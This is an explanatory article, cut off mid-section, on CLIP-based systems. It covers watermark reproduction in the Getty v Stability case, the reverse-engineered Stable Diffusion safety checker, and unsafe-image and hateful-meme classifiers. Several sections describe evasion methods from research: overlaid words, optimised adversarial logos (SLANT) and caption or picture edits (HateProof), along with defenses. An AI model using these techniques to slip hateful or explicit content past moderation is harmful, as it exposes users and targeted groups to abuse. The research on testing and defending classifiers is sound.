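The experts in the Getty case agreed that Stable Diffusion draws what look like Getty watermarks, often distorted, because it memorized them from its training images. They thought a model probably has to be trained on many different images with the watermark, each with a different caption, to reproduce it on new pictures. If the watermark appeared on only one picture, repeated many times, the model would memorize the whole picture.

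They also agreed that some prompts often produce a watermark and others hardly ever do. In September 2022, a notice to Stability's chief executive warned that prompts with the phrase "vector art" very frequently produced a repeated iStock watermark. Another user wrote to Getty about a prompt that put the iStock mark on well over half the images. The phrase "news photo" also made a watermark more likely, probably because Getty's sites hold so many news photos.

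But users also got watermarks from prompts with no obvious link to a stock agency. "Photo of two girls hugging" produced one with version 2.1, and so did a prompt for a Japanese temple garden in blossom. The user who wrote the garden prompt reported that about half the images had something like Getty's gray stamp. Stable Diffusion accepts a negative prompt, a list of things to leave out. One user said that adding "watermark" or "text" to it usually solved the problem, but others who tried this still got watermarks.

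### What the High Court found about each version

Getty argued that Stability had infringed its trade marks by supplying pictures with Getty watermarks. The High Court of Justice first had to decide, for each version of Stability's model, whether at least one user in the United Kingdom had probably received such a picture. Getty did not have to show how often this happened, because Stability did not argue that it happened too rarely to matter.

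| Version | Getty Images watermark | iStock watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Yes | No |
| XL | No | No |
| 1.6 | No | No |

A "no" means that Getty had not proved that any ordinary user in the country had received the watermark. It does not mean that the model could never draw one. (Version 1.6 came out in November 2023 and uses the design of XL, despite its lower number.)

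Getty's lawyers had tried to produce watermarks. Some of their prompts were captions copied from Getty's websites, and others were the same captions reworded by ChatGPT. These prompts produced watermarks in versions 1.2 to 2.1 of Stable Diffusion, but the judge found no evidence that real users write such prompts. In a sample of 10,000 real prompts, only one repeated five or more words of a Getty caption, and those words were a common phrase, "a flower in the middle of the desert". The judge did accept the results for "news photo" and "vector art", because people had used those phrases outside the lawsuit.

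Getty's 2,600 attempts with XL and version 1.6 produced no watermarks. Separate Getty experiments, run for another part of the case, produced one distorted Getty watermark from XL and three from version 1.6. The judge concluded that Stability's later filtering was good enough to prevent watermarks in normal use. Getty's staff had searched Reddit, Discord and Twitter and found no examples from either model after release, although users had posted many from earlier versions.

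Stability ran tests of its own. It took 1,000 random prompts by real users and generated 4,000 images with each of four versions, from 1.4 to XL. None had a watermark, not even those from version 1.4, which everyone agreed could produce them. With no hits in 1,000 random prompts, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3% of prompts:

$$(1-0.003)^{1000}\approx 0.05$$

There could still be many watermarked images, because Stability held more than 243 million images that users had made on DreamStudio, its web service. If only 0.03% of them had a watermark, that would be about 73,000 images. The prompts may also have come disproportionately from artists. Both experts thought the test probably underestimated the problem and Getty's prompts probably overestimated it. Neither side checked a large sample of the DreamStudio images, which would have given a much better estimate.

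### How limited the ruling was

Getty's victory was narrow even for the versions with a "yes". Stability was responsible for versions 1.1 to 1.4 only where people used them through its own online services. It was not liable for the downloadable copies of those versions, because the academic group that developed the original model had published them. Watermarks also had to be legible enough to compare with the trade mark, and many were too smudged to recognise.

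According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge found infringement for a limited number of images under sections 10(1) and 10(2) of the Trade Marks Act 1994. Section 10(1) covers identical signs used for identical goods or services, and section 10(2) covers similar ones that are likely to confuse people. Getty also claimed under section 10(3) that the pictures harmed its marks' reputation, but this claim failed for lack of evidence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes the infringement as "historic" and "extremely limited" in scope.

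The court held that Stability, not the person who typed the prompt, had used the trade mark. This may be the more important finding for companies that offer image generators. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, points out that it is less clear who uses the mark if a user asks for it by name. The court did not have to settle that question because Getty had agreed not to rely on images from prompts that contained its marks.

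Both sides asked for permission to appeal. On December 16, 2025, in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the same judge refused Stability permission to challenge the trade mark findings. She allowed Getty to appeal on a separate copyright claim, which depends on whether the model itself is an "infringing copy" of the photographs. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took that claim to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Getty has also sued Stability's parent company in the United States.

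By the time of the December ruling, Stability had retired all the versions in question. Retiring them does not disable the copies people had already downloaded, because those run on the users' own computers.

### CLIP selection or plain frequency

The court case is good evidence that watermarks in the training data cause watermarks in the output. It doesn't show how much CLIP-score filtering contributed. The experts discussed how often the mark appeared and which prompts produced it, but a mark could appear often simply because stock sites publish hundreds of millions of pictures.

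The filter could plausibly have made a large difference. Suppose stock photos make up 5% of a raw web collection and 60% of them pass, compared with 30% of the whole collection. Their share then doubles:

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.60}{0.30}=0.10$$

Only the overall pass rate of 30% comes from a real filter, which Hong and colleagues studied. Stable Diffusion's developers also selected some training images by a score for visual appeal, which may again have favored professional photographs.

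CLIP filtering is evidently not enough to produce watermarks. All the versions in the case, including XL, were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, which had all been filtered with CLIP. Watermarks still became rare in the output after Stability removed more of the watermarked training images. The comparison is not controlled, because XL also differed from the earlier versions in its design and text encoders, but it suggests that the frequency of watermarks in the training data matters more than CLIP filtering.

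None of these studies separates the two causes. A direct test would take three equally large training sets from a raw collection such as CommonPool. The first would be a random sample, the second would contain pairs with high CLIP scores, and the third would also contain high-scoring pairs, but with enough watermarked images replaced to match the random sample's share. Researchers would train the same generator on each set, give all three models the same prompts and count the watermarks in the output. If the third model produced about as many as the first, CLIP selection would affect the count only by making watermarked images more common in the training data.

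An experiment needing far fewer resources could measure how the mark itself affects the score. Researchers could add an agency's banner to clean photos and score both versions of each photo against a caption that names the agency and one that doesn't. Lin and colleagues' measurements on LAION don't isolate this effect because they averaged over all kinds of text.

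## Unsafe-image classifiers built on CLIP embeddings

Stable Diffusion's safety checker embeds each generated image with CLIP's image encoder and blacks out the image if the embedding is too close to one of several unsafe concepts. Other moderation classifiers pass CLIP image embeddings to a small trained model. Because these embeddings also reflect words visible in the image, those words can cause a classifier to let a harmful image through or block a harmless one.

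### Stored concepts and thresholds

Stable Diffusion's developers did not document the checker, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its rule from the code of version 1.4. The checker stores 17 text embeddings $c_1,\dots,c_{17}$, each with its own threshold $\tau_k$. It blocks an image with embedding $x$ if, for at least one concept,

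$$x\cdot c_k \;>\; \tau_k-\delta$$

$\delta$ is normally zero. The checker also stores three "special care" concepts. If the image is close to one of them, $\delta$ becomes positive, which lowers all 17 thresholds.

The developers published the embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the exact words for 15 of the 17 concepts and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 refer to nudity or sex, and the special care concepts refer to children. None of the checker's concepts covers violence or hate.

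False alarms can happen without text in the image. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures. It blocked none when they replaced the name with "Joe Biden", "a man" or "a woman". CLIP evidently places some harmless subjects close to the unsafe concepts.

### Small classifiers trained on the embedding

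LAION's unsafe-content detector is a small neural network $h$ that takes an embedding from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and produces a score between 0 and 1. With $\sigma$ as the function that squeezes any number into that range, the detector flags an image when

$$\sigma\big(h(x)\big) > t$$

The user chooses the threshold $t$. Schuhmann and colleagues collected about 682,000 training images, most of them by searching LAION-400M for pictures whose CLIP embeddings were close to keywords for five categories, two harmless and three sexual. Some of the images came from art collections. Such a search can favor pictures that contain a keyword as text. Some images may therefore have entered the sexual categories because of their lettering, though nobody has measured how many, and these would have trained the detector to treat the words as evidence.

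The paper reports that an earlier version of the detector, which did not use CLIP embeddings, missed about 4% of sexual images and wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless ones. These error rates don't describe the later version that LAION adopted.

Q16 covers a broader range of content. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, named it after a question in a standard questionnaire for documenting data sets, which asks about offensive or threatening content. Q16 compares an image with two embeddings, $z_-$ for inappropriate content and $z_+$ for its opposite. Both started as embeddings of written phrases, and training then adjusted them on photographs that people had rated as morally bad or good. With both scaled to length 1, Q16 flags an image when

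$$x\cdot(z_- - z_+) > 0$$

This is a linear classifier like the one in the "pizza" example, with $w=z_- - z_+$ and $b=0$. Its output matched the human ratings for 96.3% of the photographs held back for testing.

### How a word causes a miss or a false alarm

Take a checker with a single unsafe concept and a threshold of 0.20. The scores below are invented.

| Image | Score without lettering | Score with lettering |
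|---|---|---|
| Explicit photo, with a harmless word added | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Newsstand, with a headline about a sex crime | 0.14 | 0.22 |

An unsafe-image checker correctly classifies an explicit photo and an ordinary street scene when neither contains text. Adding a harmless word to the explicit photo moves its embedding away from the unsafe concept, so the checker lets it through. A headline in the street scene moves that image's embedding toward the unsafe concept, so the checker blocks it.

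Lowering the threshold to 0.18 would catch the explicit photo, but it would still block the newsstand, and probably other harmless pictures too. Raising it to 0.23 would let the newsstand through, but it would also let the explicit photo through, even without the added word. Adjusting the threshold trades misses for false alarms, but no setting classifies both altered images correctly, because the lettering has given the harmless one the higher score.

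The best compromise depends on the cost of each error. If $p$ is a reliable probability that an image is unsafe, and a miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm $C_f$, flagging the image is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag anything above about 5%. This calculation fails if the scores are unreliable for images with text. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* page, which documents LAION's detector as a tool for cleaning image collections, advises users to review a sample of scores before choosing a threshold. That sample should include posters, screenshots and signs as well as plain photographs.

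The special care rule could also cause false alarms. A sign for a children's swimming class could bring a pool photo close enough to one of the special care concepts to lower all the thresholds. The photo might then be blocked even if the sign had not raised the photo's score for any of the 17 unsafe concepts. This follows from the rule, but Rando and colleagues did not test it.

### Tests on offensive words

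Few studies have tested these classifiers on written words, and the available results mainly cover harmful images that the classifiers failed to flag. For *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made 23 images that each showed only a slur or hateful slang term, and 39 that each showed only a hate symbol. They also tested 604 pictures in which the same written terms blended into a harmless scene. The table gives the share of images that each classifier flagged.

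| Classifier | Written term alone | Symbol alone | Written term blended into a scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65% | 23% | 3% |
| Q16 | 70% | 85% | 21% |
| Best of four commercial services | 22% | 44% | 1% |

The first column shows that lettering alone can push an embedding past the boundary. The safety checker flagged 15 of the 23 written terms, although none of its concepts is about hate. Some of the terms may be close to its sexual concepts because vulgar words often appear together on the web. With only 23 images, the true rates could be 20 percentage points higher or lower.

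The commercial services are not a fair comparison for every kind of content. For example, *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's service checks for hate only in text input, not in images.

Hard-to-see words explain only part of the low rates in the last column. Human annotators noticed the message immediately in 248 of the 604 pictures, and the safety checker flagged only 7% of those. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) reports that ready-made classifiers still do poorly on such images. A detector trained for the task reached 93.2% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to harmful and harmless images. It correctly classified 90.6% of harmless pictures with hidden digits and wrongly flagged the rest.

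In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025), five image generators produced pictures containing insults, slurs or sexual terms. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged between 27% and 46% of the pictures, depending on the generator. The Multi-Headed Detector, a classifier trained on CLIP embeddings of generated images, flagged 6% to 16%. A text classifier applied to the words extracted by OCR flagged 50% to 91%.

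Some unflagged pictures in that test are not clear misses, because weaker image generators garbled some of the words. All three methods caught the most in pictures generated by FLUX, which also produced the most legible words. Still, people could recognize many misspelled insults that the text classifier failed to flag.

The gap between the two CLIP-based methods may come from their design. The safety checker compares images with text embeddings, and Materzyńska and colleagues found that CLIP places a picture of a word close to the typed word and much farther from photographs of what the word names. A classifier trained only on pictures of unsafe scenes may therefore respond less to lettering. The evidence for this is weak because the methods also differ in the content they cover and their thresholds.

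Neither study reports how often the classifiers flagged similar pictures of harmless words, so a high detection rate could partly reflect a tendency to flag any large lettering.

### What labeling experiments suggest

These tests don't show what happens when someone adds a word to an ordinary photograph. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of about 10,000 images, compares eight classifiers but tests their robustness with noise and small pixel changes, not overlaid text. The closest evidence on unsafe images being missed comes from hateful memes. Qraitem and colleagues found in *SLANT* that pasted logos could make CLIP-based classifiers pass hateful content.

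In labeling experiments, words mislead CLIP more easily when the image already resembles what they name. A headline or sign with an unsafe meaning should therefore cause more false alarms on borderline pictures, such as beach photos, medical drawings and paintings of nudes.

*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) added single words to 30,940 ImageNet photographs that a CLIP model had labeled correctly. The model then mislabeled some of them, and a fair number of the wrong labels did not match the added word. A word can therefore shift an image's embedding in directions other than toward the word's own meaning, and it may affect a moderation classifier even if the word is not one of the classifier's concepts.

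These results are better evidence for false alarms than for misses, at least for the safety checker. Text can change an image's label while hardly lowering the correct label's score, but the checker will miss an image it would otherwise block only if the score for the unsafe concept drops below the threshold. Lettering lowered the correct score for some of Lin and colleagues' images, but the size of this effect on unsafe images is unknown. Q16 can miss an image without such a drop, because a word can also cause a miss by raising the similarity to $z_+$.

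### Errors in a cleaned training collection

People also use these classifiers to decide which images to train on. Schuhmann and colleagues applied both Q16 and LAION's detector to LAION-5B. The detector tagged 3% of images as sexual, and they left most potentially offensive images in the collection so that users could choose for themselves. They warned that the tags are imperfect and do not make a subset safe for use in products. When they trained one image generator, they removed image-text pairs tagged as definitely or probably sexual.

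In a large collection, even low error rates affect many images. Suppose 3% of a billion images are unsafe, and the classifier misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Filtering then leaves 3 million unsafe images in the collection and discards 19.4 million harmless ones, which make up more than 40% of all discarded images.

If lettering causes some of the errors, false alarms would fall more often on sexual-health leaflets, book covers and news pages, and a model trained on the cleaned data would have fewer examples of them. Unsafe images that the classifier missed would more often have harmless words on them. No study has yet measured either effect.

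Deleting every image that Q16 flags would affect some ImageNet classes much more than others. Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 on ImageNet with a setting meant to catch everything potentially inappropriate, and it flagged 40,501 images, about 3% of the data set. Of these, 797 were from the "gasmask" class, equal to about 60% of an average ImageNet class. Deleting them would have made gas masks much harder to learn. Some flagged images had offensive writing on objects, but the study does not show whether the writing or something else in the picture triggered the flag. Schramowski and colleagues recommend reviewing and documenting flagged images instead of deleting them automatically.

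### Moderation by vision-language models

A vision-language model can read a headline and consider where it appears. In principle, it can distinguish a newspaper report of a crime from a picture of the crime, or a disease's name used in a hospital from the same name used as an insult. It can also apply a written policy, whereas the safety checker can only compare an image with its fixed concepts.

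Early vision-language models such as GPT-4V did not clearly make better decisions than CLIP-based classifiers such as Q16. On the hate category of *UnsafeBench*, Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the others, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. The published scores imply that about 15% of the images were hateful. At that rate, in a batch of 1,000 images, Q16 would miss about 46 hateful images and wrongly flag 141 harmless ones, while GPT-4V would miss 22 and wrongly flag 361. These rates cover hateful images in general, so they don't show how much of the error comes from text.

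Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a smaller vision-language model trained for moderation, with an adjustable threshold. On Google's own test for violent images, the model missed 9.6% of them, and its published precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless images. GPT-4o mini missed none but wrongly flagged about 70%. *ShieldGemma 2* lists as a limitation that the model is not designed for images that become harmful when a picture is combined with overlaid text.

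Qu, Yang and colleagues tested nine vision-language models, and none recognized more than about 10% of the hateful messages blended into scenes. Many such models use CLIP-type image encoders, which may have lost the message before the language model could interpret it. By contrast, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only 3 points on SCAM's plainly visible notes, which suggests that strong models can distinguish an ordinary written word from the object beside it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

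CLIP-based classifiers were cheaper to run than GPT-4V in 2024. Qu, Shen and colleagues spent about $20 and 50 minutes classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V. At that price, checking the 2.32 billion image-text pairs in LAION-2B would have cost about $46 million. LAION's builders embedded 312 images per second on one graphics processor, and running a small classifier on the embeddings adds little computing time.

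A platform could save money by using CLIP for most images and sending only those that score near the threshold to a vision-language model. But text in an image can move its score well past the threshold, as the confident "pizza" label shows, so the platform should also send images in which a text detector finds prominent words.

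## Hateful-meme classifiers and edited captions

A meme is usually a picture with a short text written across it, and the text is part of the message. A system that labels dog photos can ignore the word "pizza" written on one, but a hateful-meme classifier has to interpret the text and picture together. Someone trying to get a hateful meme past the classifier can edit either the text or the picture.

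Most research uses the 10,000 memes of the Hateful Memes Challenge, a competition that Facebook launched in 2020. In one example, "love the way you smell today" is an insult on a picture of a skunk but harmless on a picture of a rose. The dataset contains many such harmless variants of hateful memes, called benign confounders. Some keep the text and change the picture, and others do the reverse. A classifier that uses only the text gives the skunk and rose memes the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

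### The same words by two routes

Kumar and Nandakumar (2022), in *Hate-CLIPper*, built a classifier on top of CLIP's two encoders, which they left unchanged. The text encoder receives the meme's caption. The data set supplies the caption as text, but a platform would have to extract it with text recognition. The image encoder receives the whole picture, including the lettering. A small trained layer after each encoder produces a vector of 1,024 numbers, $p$ for the picture and $q$ for the caption. Hate-CLIPper then multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other:

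$$R_{jk}=p_j\,q_k$$

This gives about a million products, which another small network uses to decide whether the meme is hateful. Multiplying lets the classifier respond to combinations that neither vector contains alone, such as a skunk in the picture and "you" in the caption. A smaller version keeps only the 1,024 products $p_j q_j$, which pair numbers in the same position. Adding them would give the dot product of the two vectors, the operation used to compute a CLIP score, but the network receives each product separately.

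The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random hateful meme gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The smaller version reached 85.8%, the full one 85.1%, and a classifier that joined the two vectors end to end 83.8%. People scored 82.65% on the same task. The smaller version had 5 million trainable parameters, compared with 1.1 billion for the full one.

Since CLIP's image encoder responds to written words, the caption reaches the classifier twice, once as text and once as part of the picture. Editing the meme can make the two disagree. If an edit changes $p_j$ by $a_j$ and $q_j$ by $b_j$, their product changes by

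$$(p_j+a_j)(q_j+b_j)-p_jq_j \;=\; p_j b_j + a_j q_j + a_j b_j$$

An edit that makes the text recognizer misread the caption but hardly affects CLIP's image encoder makes the $b_j$ large and leaves the $a_j$ small. Adding a logo without text does the opposite, because the recognized caption stays the same. In both cases the error carries into the products, since each one multiplies a number from the affected route by a number from the route that is still correct. Training only on unedited memes gives a classifier few examples of such disagreement between the routes.

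### Nine edits in HateProof

*HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few studies that rerun text recognition after editing a meme. It used Google's text recognizer on three collections: Hateful Memes, HarMeme (about COVID-19 and a US election) and MAMI (about women). It tested nine edits that need little technical skill and leave the message clear to people. Three targeted the text, by adding a friendly word or making the lettering harder to recognize. Five degraded the whole picture with noise or distortion, and one combined the two approaches.

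None of the three tested classifiers uses CLIP. UNITER and VisualBERT process the caption together with regions of the picture that contain objects, and the third combines features from a text model and an ordinary image network. The table shows UNITER's results, which I averaged within each group of edits. Scores are macro-F1, which balances missed hateful memes against false alarms and weights the hateful and harmless classes equally.

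| Data set | Score before editing | Drop, text edits | Drop, picture edits | Drop, both | Recovered by combined defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 63.5 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| MAMI | 85.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.3 | −2.3 |
| HarMeme | 78.5 | 4.1 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 0.9 |

A negative drop means that the score improved after the edit. Some individual drops are much larger than the averages. The abstract gives the biggest drop as about 10%, but one picture edit lowered the three classifiers' scores by 25 to 28 points on HarMeme. Adding the friendly word made almost no difference on any collection.

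Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that picture edits reduce classifier performance more than text edits. But noise across the whole picture also covers the lettering, so the text recognizer may have made more mistakes too. The scores don't separate these two effects. A CLIP-based classifier might do better, because its image encoder could still pick up words that the recognizer missed. It might also do worse, because noise would affect how both the encoder and the recognizer read the text.

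The defenses helped only in some cases. One was adversarial training, which adds small disturbances to the model's internal image and text features during training. Another, contrastive learning, teaches the model to give similar embeddings to a meme and a slightly altered copy. The last column of the table shows the average effect of combining the two models' predictions. On HarMeme, the combination recovered only 5 of the 28 points that UNITER lost to the most damaging edit. On MAMI, it worsened the results, which the researchers attribute to the poor quality of the original images.

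Adversarial training alone recovered 2.3 points on Hateful Memes and 0.5 on HarMeme, but lowered the score by 3.2 on MAMI. On Hateful Memes, the gain was larger than the drop caused by the edits, so the training may have improved the classifier generally rather than made it resistant to edits.

### When the caption matters more than the picture

A second group led by Aggarwal (Aggarwal, Mehrabanian et al., 2024) changed the meaning of memes rather than their quality. *Text or Image?* took 100 hateful memes showing well-known people and made harmless versions by replacing the person or rewriting the text. The classifier's F1 score was 0.18 higher on average for the versions with rewritten text. It usually changed its answer when the caption was rewritten, but when only the picture changed, it tended to keep flagging the meme even though it was now harmless.

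The difference between changing the text and changing the picture depended heavily on the training data. A classifier trained on Hateful Memes scored 0.75 with changed text and 0.43 with changed pictures. One trained on HarMeme scored 0.45 and 0.42.

The researchers also estimated how much each word and image patch contributed to the classifier's output. They used a method based on Shapley values, removing different combinations of words and patches and measuring how the output changed. On average, text accounted for 83% of the total contribution. Consistent with this, they found that a text classifier trained on ordinary hateful posts did about as well on unfamiliar memes as classifiers that also used the picture.

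These measurements come from a classifier that combines a text model with an ordinary image network, not from one based on CLIP. In a CLIP-based classifier, the contributions of text and picture would be harder to separate, because some of the picture's contribution could come from the lettering in it.

*Rainbow Noise* (Tong, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a CLIP-based classifier more directly, using PrideMM, a collection of 5,063 memes about the LGBTQ+ movement. It altered the captions but left the pictures unchanged. This isolates the effect of caption changes on the text encoder, whereas someone editing a real meme would normally change the lettering in the picture too. The accuracy of MemeCLIP, which adds small trained modules to CLIP, fell from 74.3% to 70.8% with the most damaging caption noise. Rewording the captions without changing their meaning had no effect. With clean captions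 and altered pictures, accuracy fell to 72.4% at worst.

Tong and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned classifiers depend much more on captions than on pictures, but for MemeCLIP the two drops differ by only about 1.5 points on a test set of 1,003 memes. MemeCLIP's accuracy was 58.9% with only the caption and 48.5% with only the picture, which still contained the words. Neither was enough on its own, but MemeCLIP was trained on both together, so these figures don't show how well a classifier trained on only one would do.

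MemeBLIP2, a classifier with a different design, was more sensitive to captions. Rewording them lowered its accuracy from 76.8% to 71.9%. As a defense, the researchers added a small module that corrects the caption's features:

$$y = x + s\,g(x)\,m(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original text embedding, $m(x)$ a learned correction, $s$ a learned scale and $g(x)$ a number between 0 and 1. The model can keep $g$ near 0 for a clear caption and raise it for a noisy one. They report that this made MemeBLIP2 the most robust model in their comparison.

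### Unrelated logos

A meme can also be edited without changing its caption. In *SLANT*, Qraitem and colleagues tested Hate-CLIPper and two other CLIP-based classifiers, Sum and ISSUES, on Hateful Memes. Sum adds the picture and text features together. ISSUES converts information from the picture into a form that CLIP's text encoder can use, then combines the results. They searched a large collection for logos that pushed each classifier toward "harmless" and pasted up to four of them on each meme. The logos had no obvious connection with harmlessness.

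The accuracy of the Sum and ISSUES classifiers fell toward 50%, which is chance level. Their detection rate, the share of hateful memes they flagged, fell almost to zero. The detection rate is more useful to a platform, because if 1% of uploads are hateful, a classifier that passes everything is still 99% accurate.

Hate-CLIPper also got worse, but it did not fall as far. Its multiplication may explain part of the difference. In a simplified version of Sum, with weights $u_j$ on the combined features, a logo that changes the picture features by $a_j$ shifts the output by $\sum_j u_j a_j$, whatever the caption says. In the smaller version of Hate-CLIPper, the shift is

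$$\sum_j u_j\,a_j\,q_j$$

A logo's effect depends on the caption's features $q_j$, so a logo that hides one hateful meme from the classifier may not hide another. *SLANT* did not test this explanation, and it does not cover ISSUES.

Randomly chosen logos had little effect, so an ordinary logo on a meme is unlikely to make the classifier miss hateful content. The danger comes from someone who can submit many memes and see the classifier's decisions.

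Qraitem and colleagues tried two defenses that need no retraining. One uses an object detector to find logos and masks them. The other makes five crops of the meme, from the corners and the center, adds a mirror image of each, and averages the classifier's outputs. A logo appears in only some of the crops, so it has less influence on the average.

Masking worked better than cropping for memes. Cropping lowered the detection rate even when there were no logos, because some crops cut off words or symbols that made the meme hateful. Mirroring may lower the rate further, since CLIP has trouble reading mirrored text. Cropping generally worked better than masking for ImageNet photographs, where the object often fills a small part of the picture.

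Masking did not always fully restore performance, and it could remove important content, such as an organization's symbol that identifies the target of an insult. Some training-data filters cover all the text before scoring, but that is not an option here because it would hide much of the message from the image encoder.

### Harmless memes that look hateful

A meme may repeat an insult to criticize it, and members of a targeted group may use a former slur for themselves with pride. In both cases, the words alone look the same as in a hateful meme. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) collects memes in which one small part decides the label. In one supportive meme about a non-binary person, replacing a single piece of wordplay would turn support into dehumanizing abuse. Recent vision-language models still have trouble with context. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), their errors on memes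 include over-sensitivity to keywords and failure to detect coded hate.

Similar memes with opposite meanings are also difficult for CLIP-based classifiers. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, found that Hate-CLIPper gives a hateful meme and its benign confounder very similar embeddings. They trained additional layers to separate such pairs. For a meme with embedding $g$, the program finds a similar meme with the same label, $g^+$, and a set of memes with the opposite label, $g^-$, including the most similar one. Training then lowers

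$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(g,\,g^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(g,\,g^+)}+\sum e^{\mathrm{sim}(g,\,g^-)}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity. Accuracy on Hateful Memes rose from 76.0% to 78.8%. *Labels or Input?* (2025) addresses the same difficulty through data, with 2,479 memes generated as neutral counterparts to those in the collection.

This training makes a classifier more sensitive to small differences, which is necessary when one word changes a meme's meaning. But the classifier must also ignore small differences that leave the meaning intact, or people could evade it with minor edits. Testing only one of these abilities can therefore be misleading. For example, a classifier that flags every meme with a certain slur would resist many edits, but it would also block memes from people who have reclaimed the word.

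The robustness studies provide little evidence about false alarms on supportive memes. PrideMM includes such memes and labels their stance, but Tong and colleagues report overall accuracy rather than how often caption noise caused these false alarms. A useful test would be to edit supportive, critical and hateful memes that contain the same words, and count misses and false alarms separately.

### Larger vision-language models

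Larger models have not removed the need for task-specific training. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o reached 66.4% accuracy on Hateful Memes without fine-tuning, while Qwen2-VL-7B, a much smaller open model, reached 78.6% after fine-tuning. Strong noise of a kind used in *HateProof* lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 72.3%.

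The researchers then trained Qwen2-VL-7B with the contrastive method and compared two ways of using its embeddings. The first was a conventional trained classifier. The second found the most similar memes in a labeled collection and took a majority vote of their labels, giving closer matches more weight.

| System | AUROC, clean | AUROC, with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3 | 80.5 | 5.8 |
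| Contrastive training, trained classifier | 91.1 | 84.4 | 6.7 |
| Contrastive training, vote of similar memes | 90.8 | 86.8 | 4.0 |
| The same vote, with noisy examples added | 90.8 | 88.4 | 2.4 |

Contrastive training improved results with and without noise, but it did not by itself reduce the drop caused by noise. The vote reduced that drop, especially after the researchers added noisy copies of labeled memes to the collection. A platform could add such copies without retraining the model, but only after discovering the edit. The test used the same kind of noise in the collection and in the new memes, so it doesn't show whether the method would help against a different edit.

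*Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (2025) also uses retrieval, in this case to warn a model about ways it might misjudge a meme. Under the same type of noise, the system reached 75.5% accuracy, about 8 points higher than the model without retrieval.

Noise had little effect on GPT-4.1's accuracy in *Rainbow Noise*. Its accuracy was 73.8% without noise and between 72.0% and 74.8% with caption noise, while picture noise raised it slightly. Tong and colleagues suggest that noise may help the model focus on general meaning, but a one-point gain is about ten memes and could be chance. They designed some of the noise to mislead classifiers, not GPT-4.1 in particular, so an attack aimed at GPT-4.1 could have a larger effect.

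A language model does not necessarily correct errors that begin in its image encoder. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder, and *SLANT* found that logos selected with CLIP also changed LLaVA's answers about whether a person looked greedy or generous. That test did not involve memes.

Answering questions about a meme before classifying it may help a model interpret the meme's meaning. Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty (2024) tested this approach in *SAFE-MEME*. It improved on the strongest open model by 2% on ordinary memes and 4.7% on a set of confounding ones, but came slightly behind GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. They did not edit the memes to avoid detection, so the gains may not hold against someone who does.

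## Image generators that write the prompt into the picture

CLIP guidance, which changes a picture step by step to raise CLIP's score for how well it matches a prompt, sometimes writes the prompt into the picture instead of drawing what the prompt describes. Most generators no longer use CLIP guidance, but many developers now fine-tune them with rewards computed by CLIP, which can bring the problem back.

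### The guidance loop

*VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, which pairs CLIP with VQGAN. VQGAN is a generator that turns a grid of numbers, the latent code $z$, into a picture.

1. The program starts from random pixels, or from a picture that the user wants to edit, and finds a latent code for it.
2. VQGAN turns the code into a picture.
3. The program makes many altered copies of the picture. Each is a random crop with further changes, such as mirroring, color shifts and noise.
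4. CLIP embeds the copies, and the program averages their distances from the prompt's embedding.
5. The program calculates how each number in $z$ affects that average, changes the numbers slightly to reduce it, and returns to step 2.

Crowson and colleagues ran 400 rounds per picture. With $K$ copies and $N$ numbers in the code, the program lowers

$$L(z)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta(x_k,y)^2+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i^2$$

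where $\theta(x_k,y)$ is the angle between the embedding of copy $k$ and that of the prompt. A smaller angle means a higher CLIP score. The second term keeps the numbers in the code small, which gave pictures a clearer structure.

Members of an online art community began sharing programs like this in early 2021. Smith and Colton tried four of them for a paper in *Late-Breaking Abstracts*, edited by Mora and Esparcia-Alcázar (2021). One of them, The Big Sleep, used CLIP to steer BigGAN, a generator trained on a thousand categories of photographs. Of the 48 pictures Smith and Colton made on a holographic theme, 39 clearly related to the prompt and three were unusable. They compared the programs' colors, textures and compositions but did not count how often lettering appeared.

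### Why letters are a cheap way to raise the score

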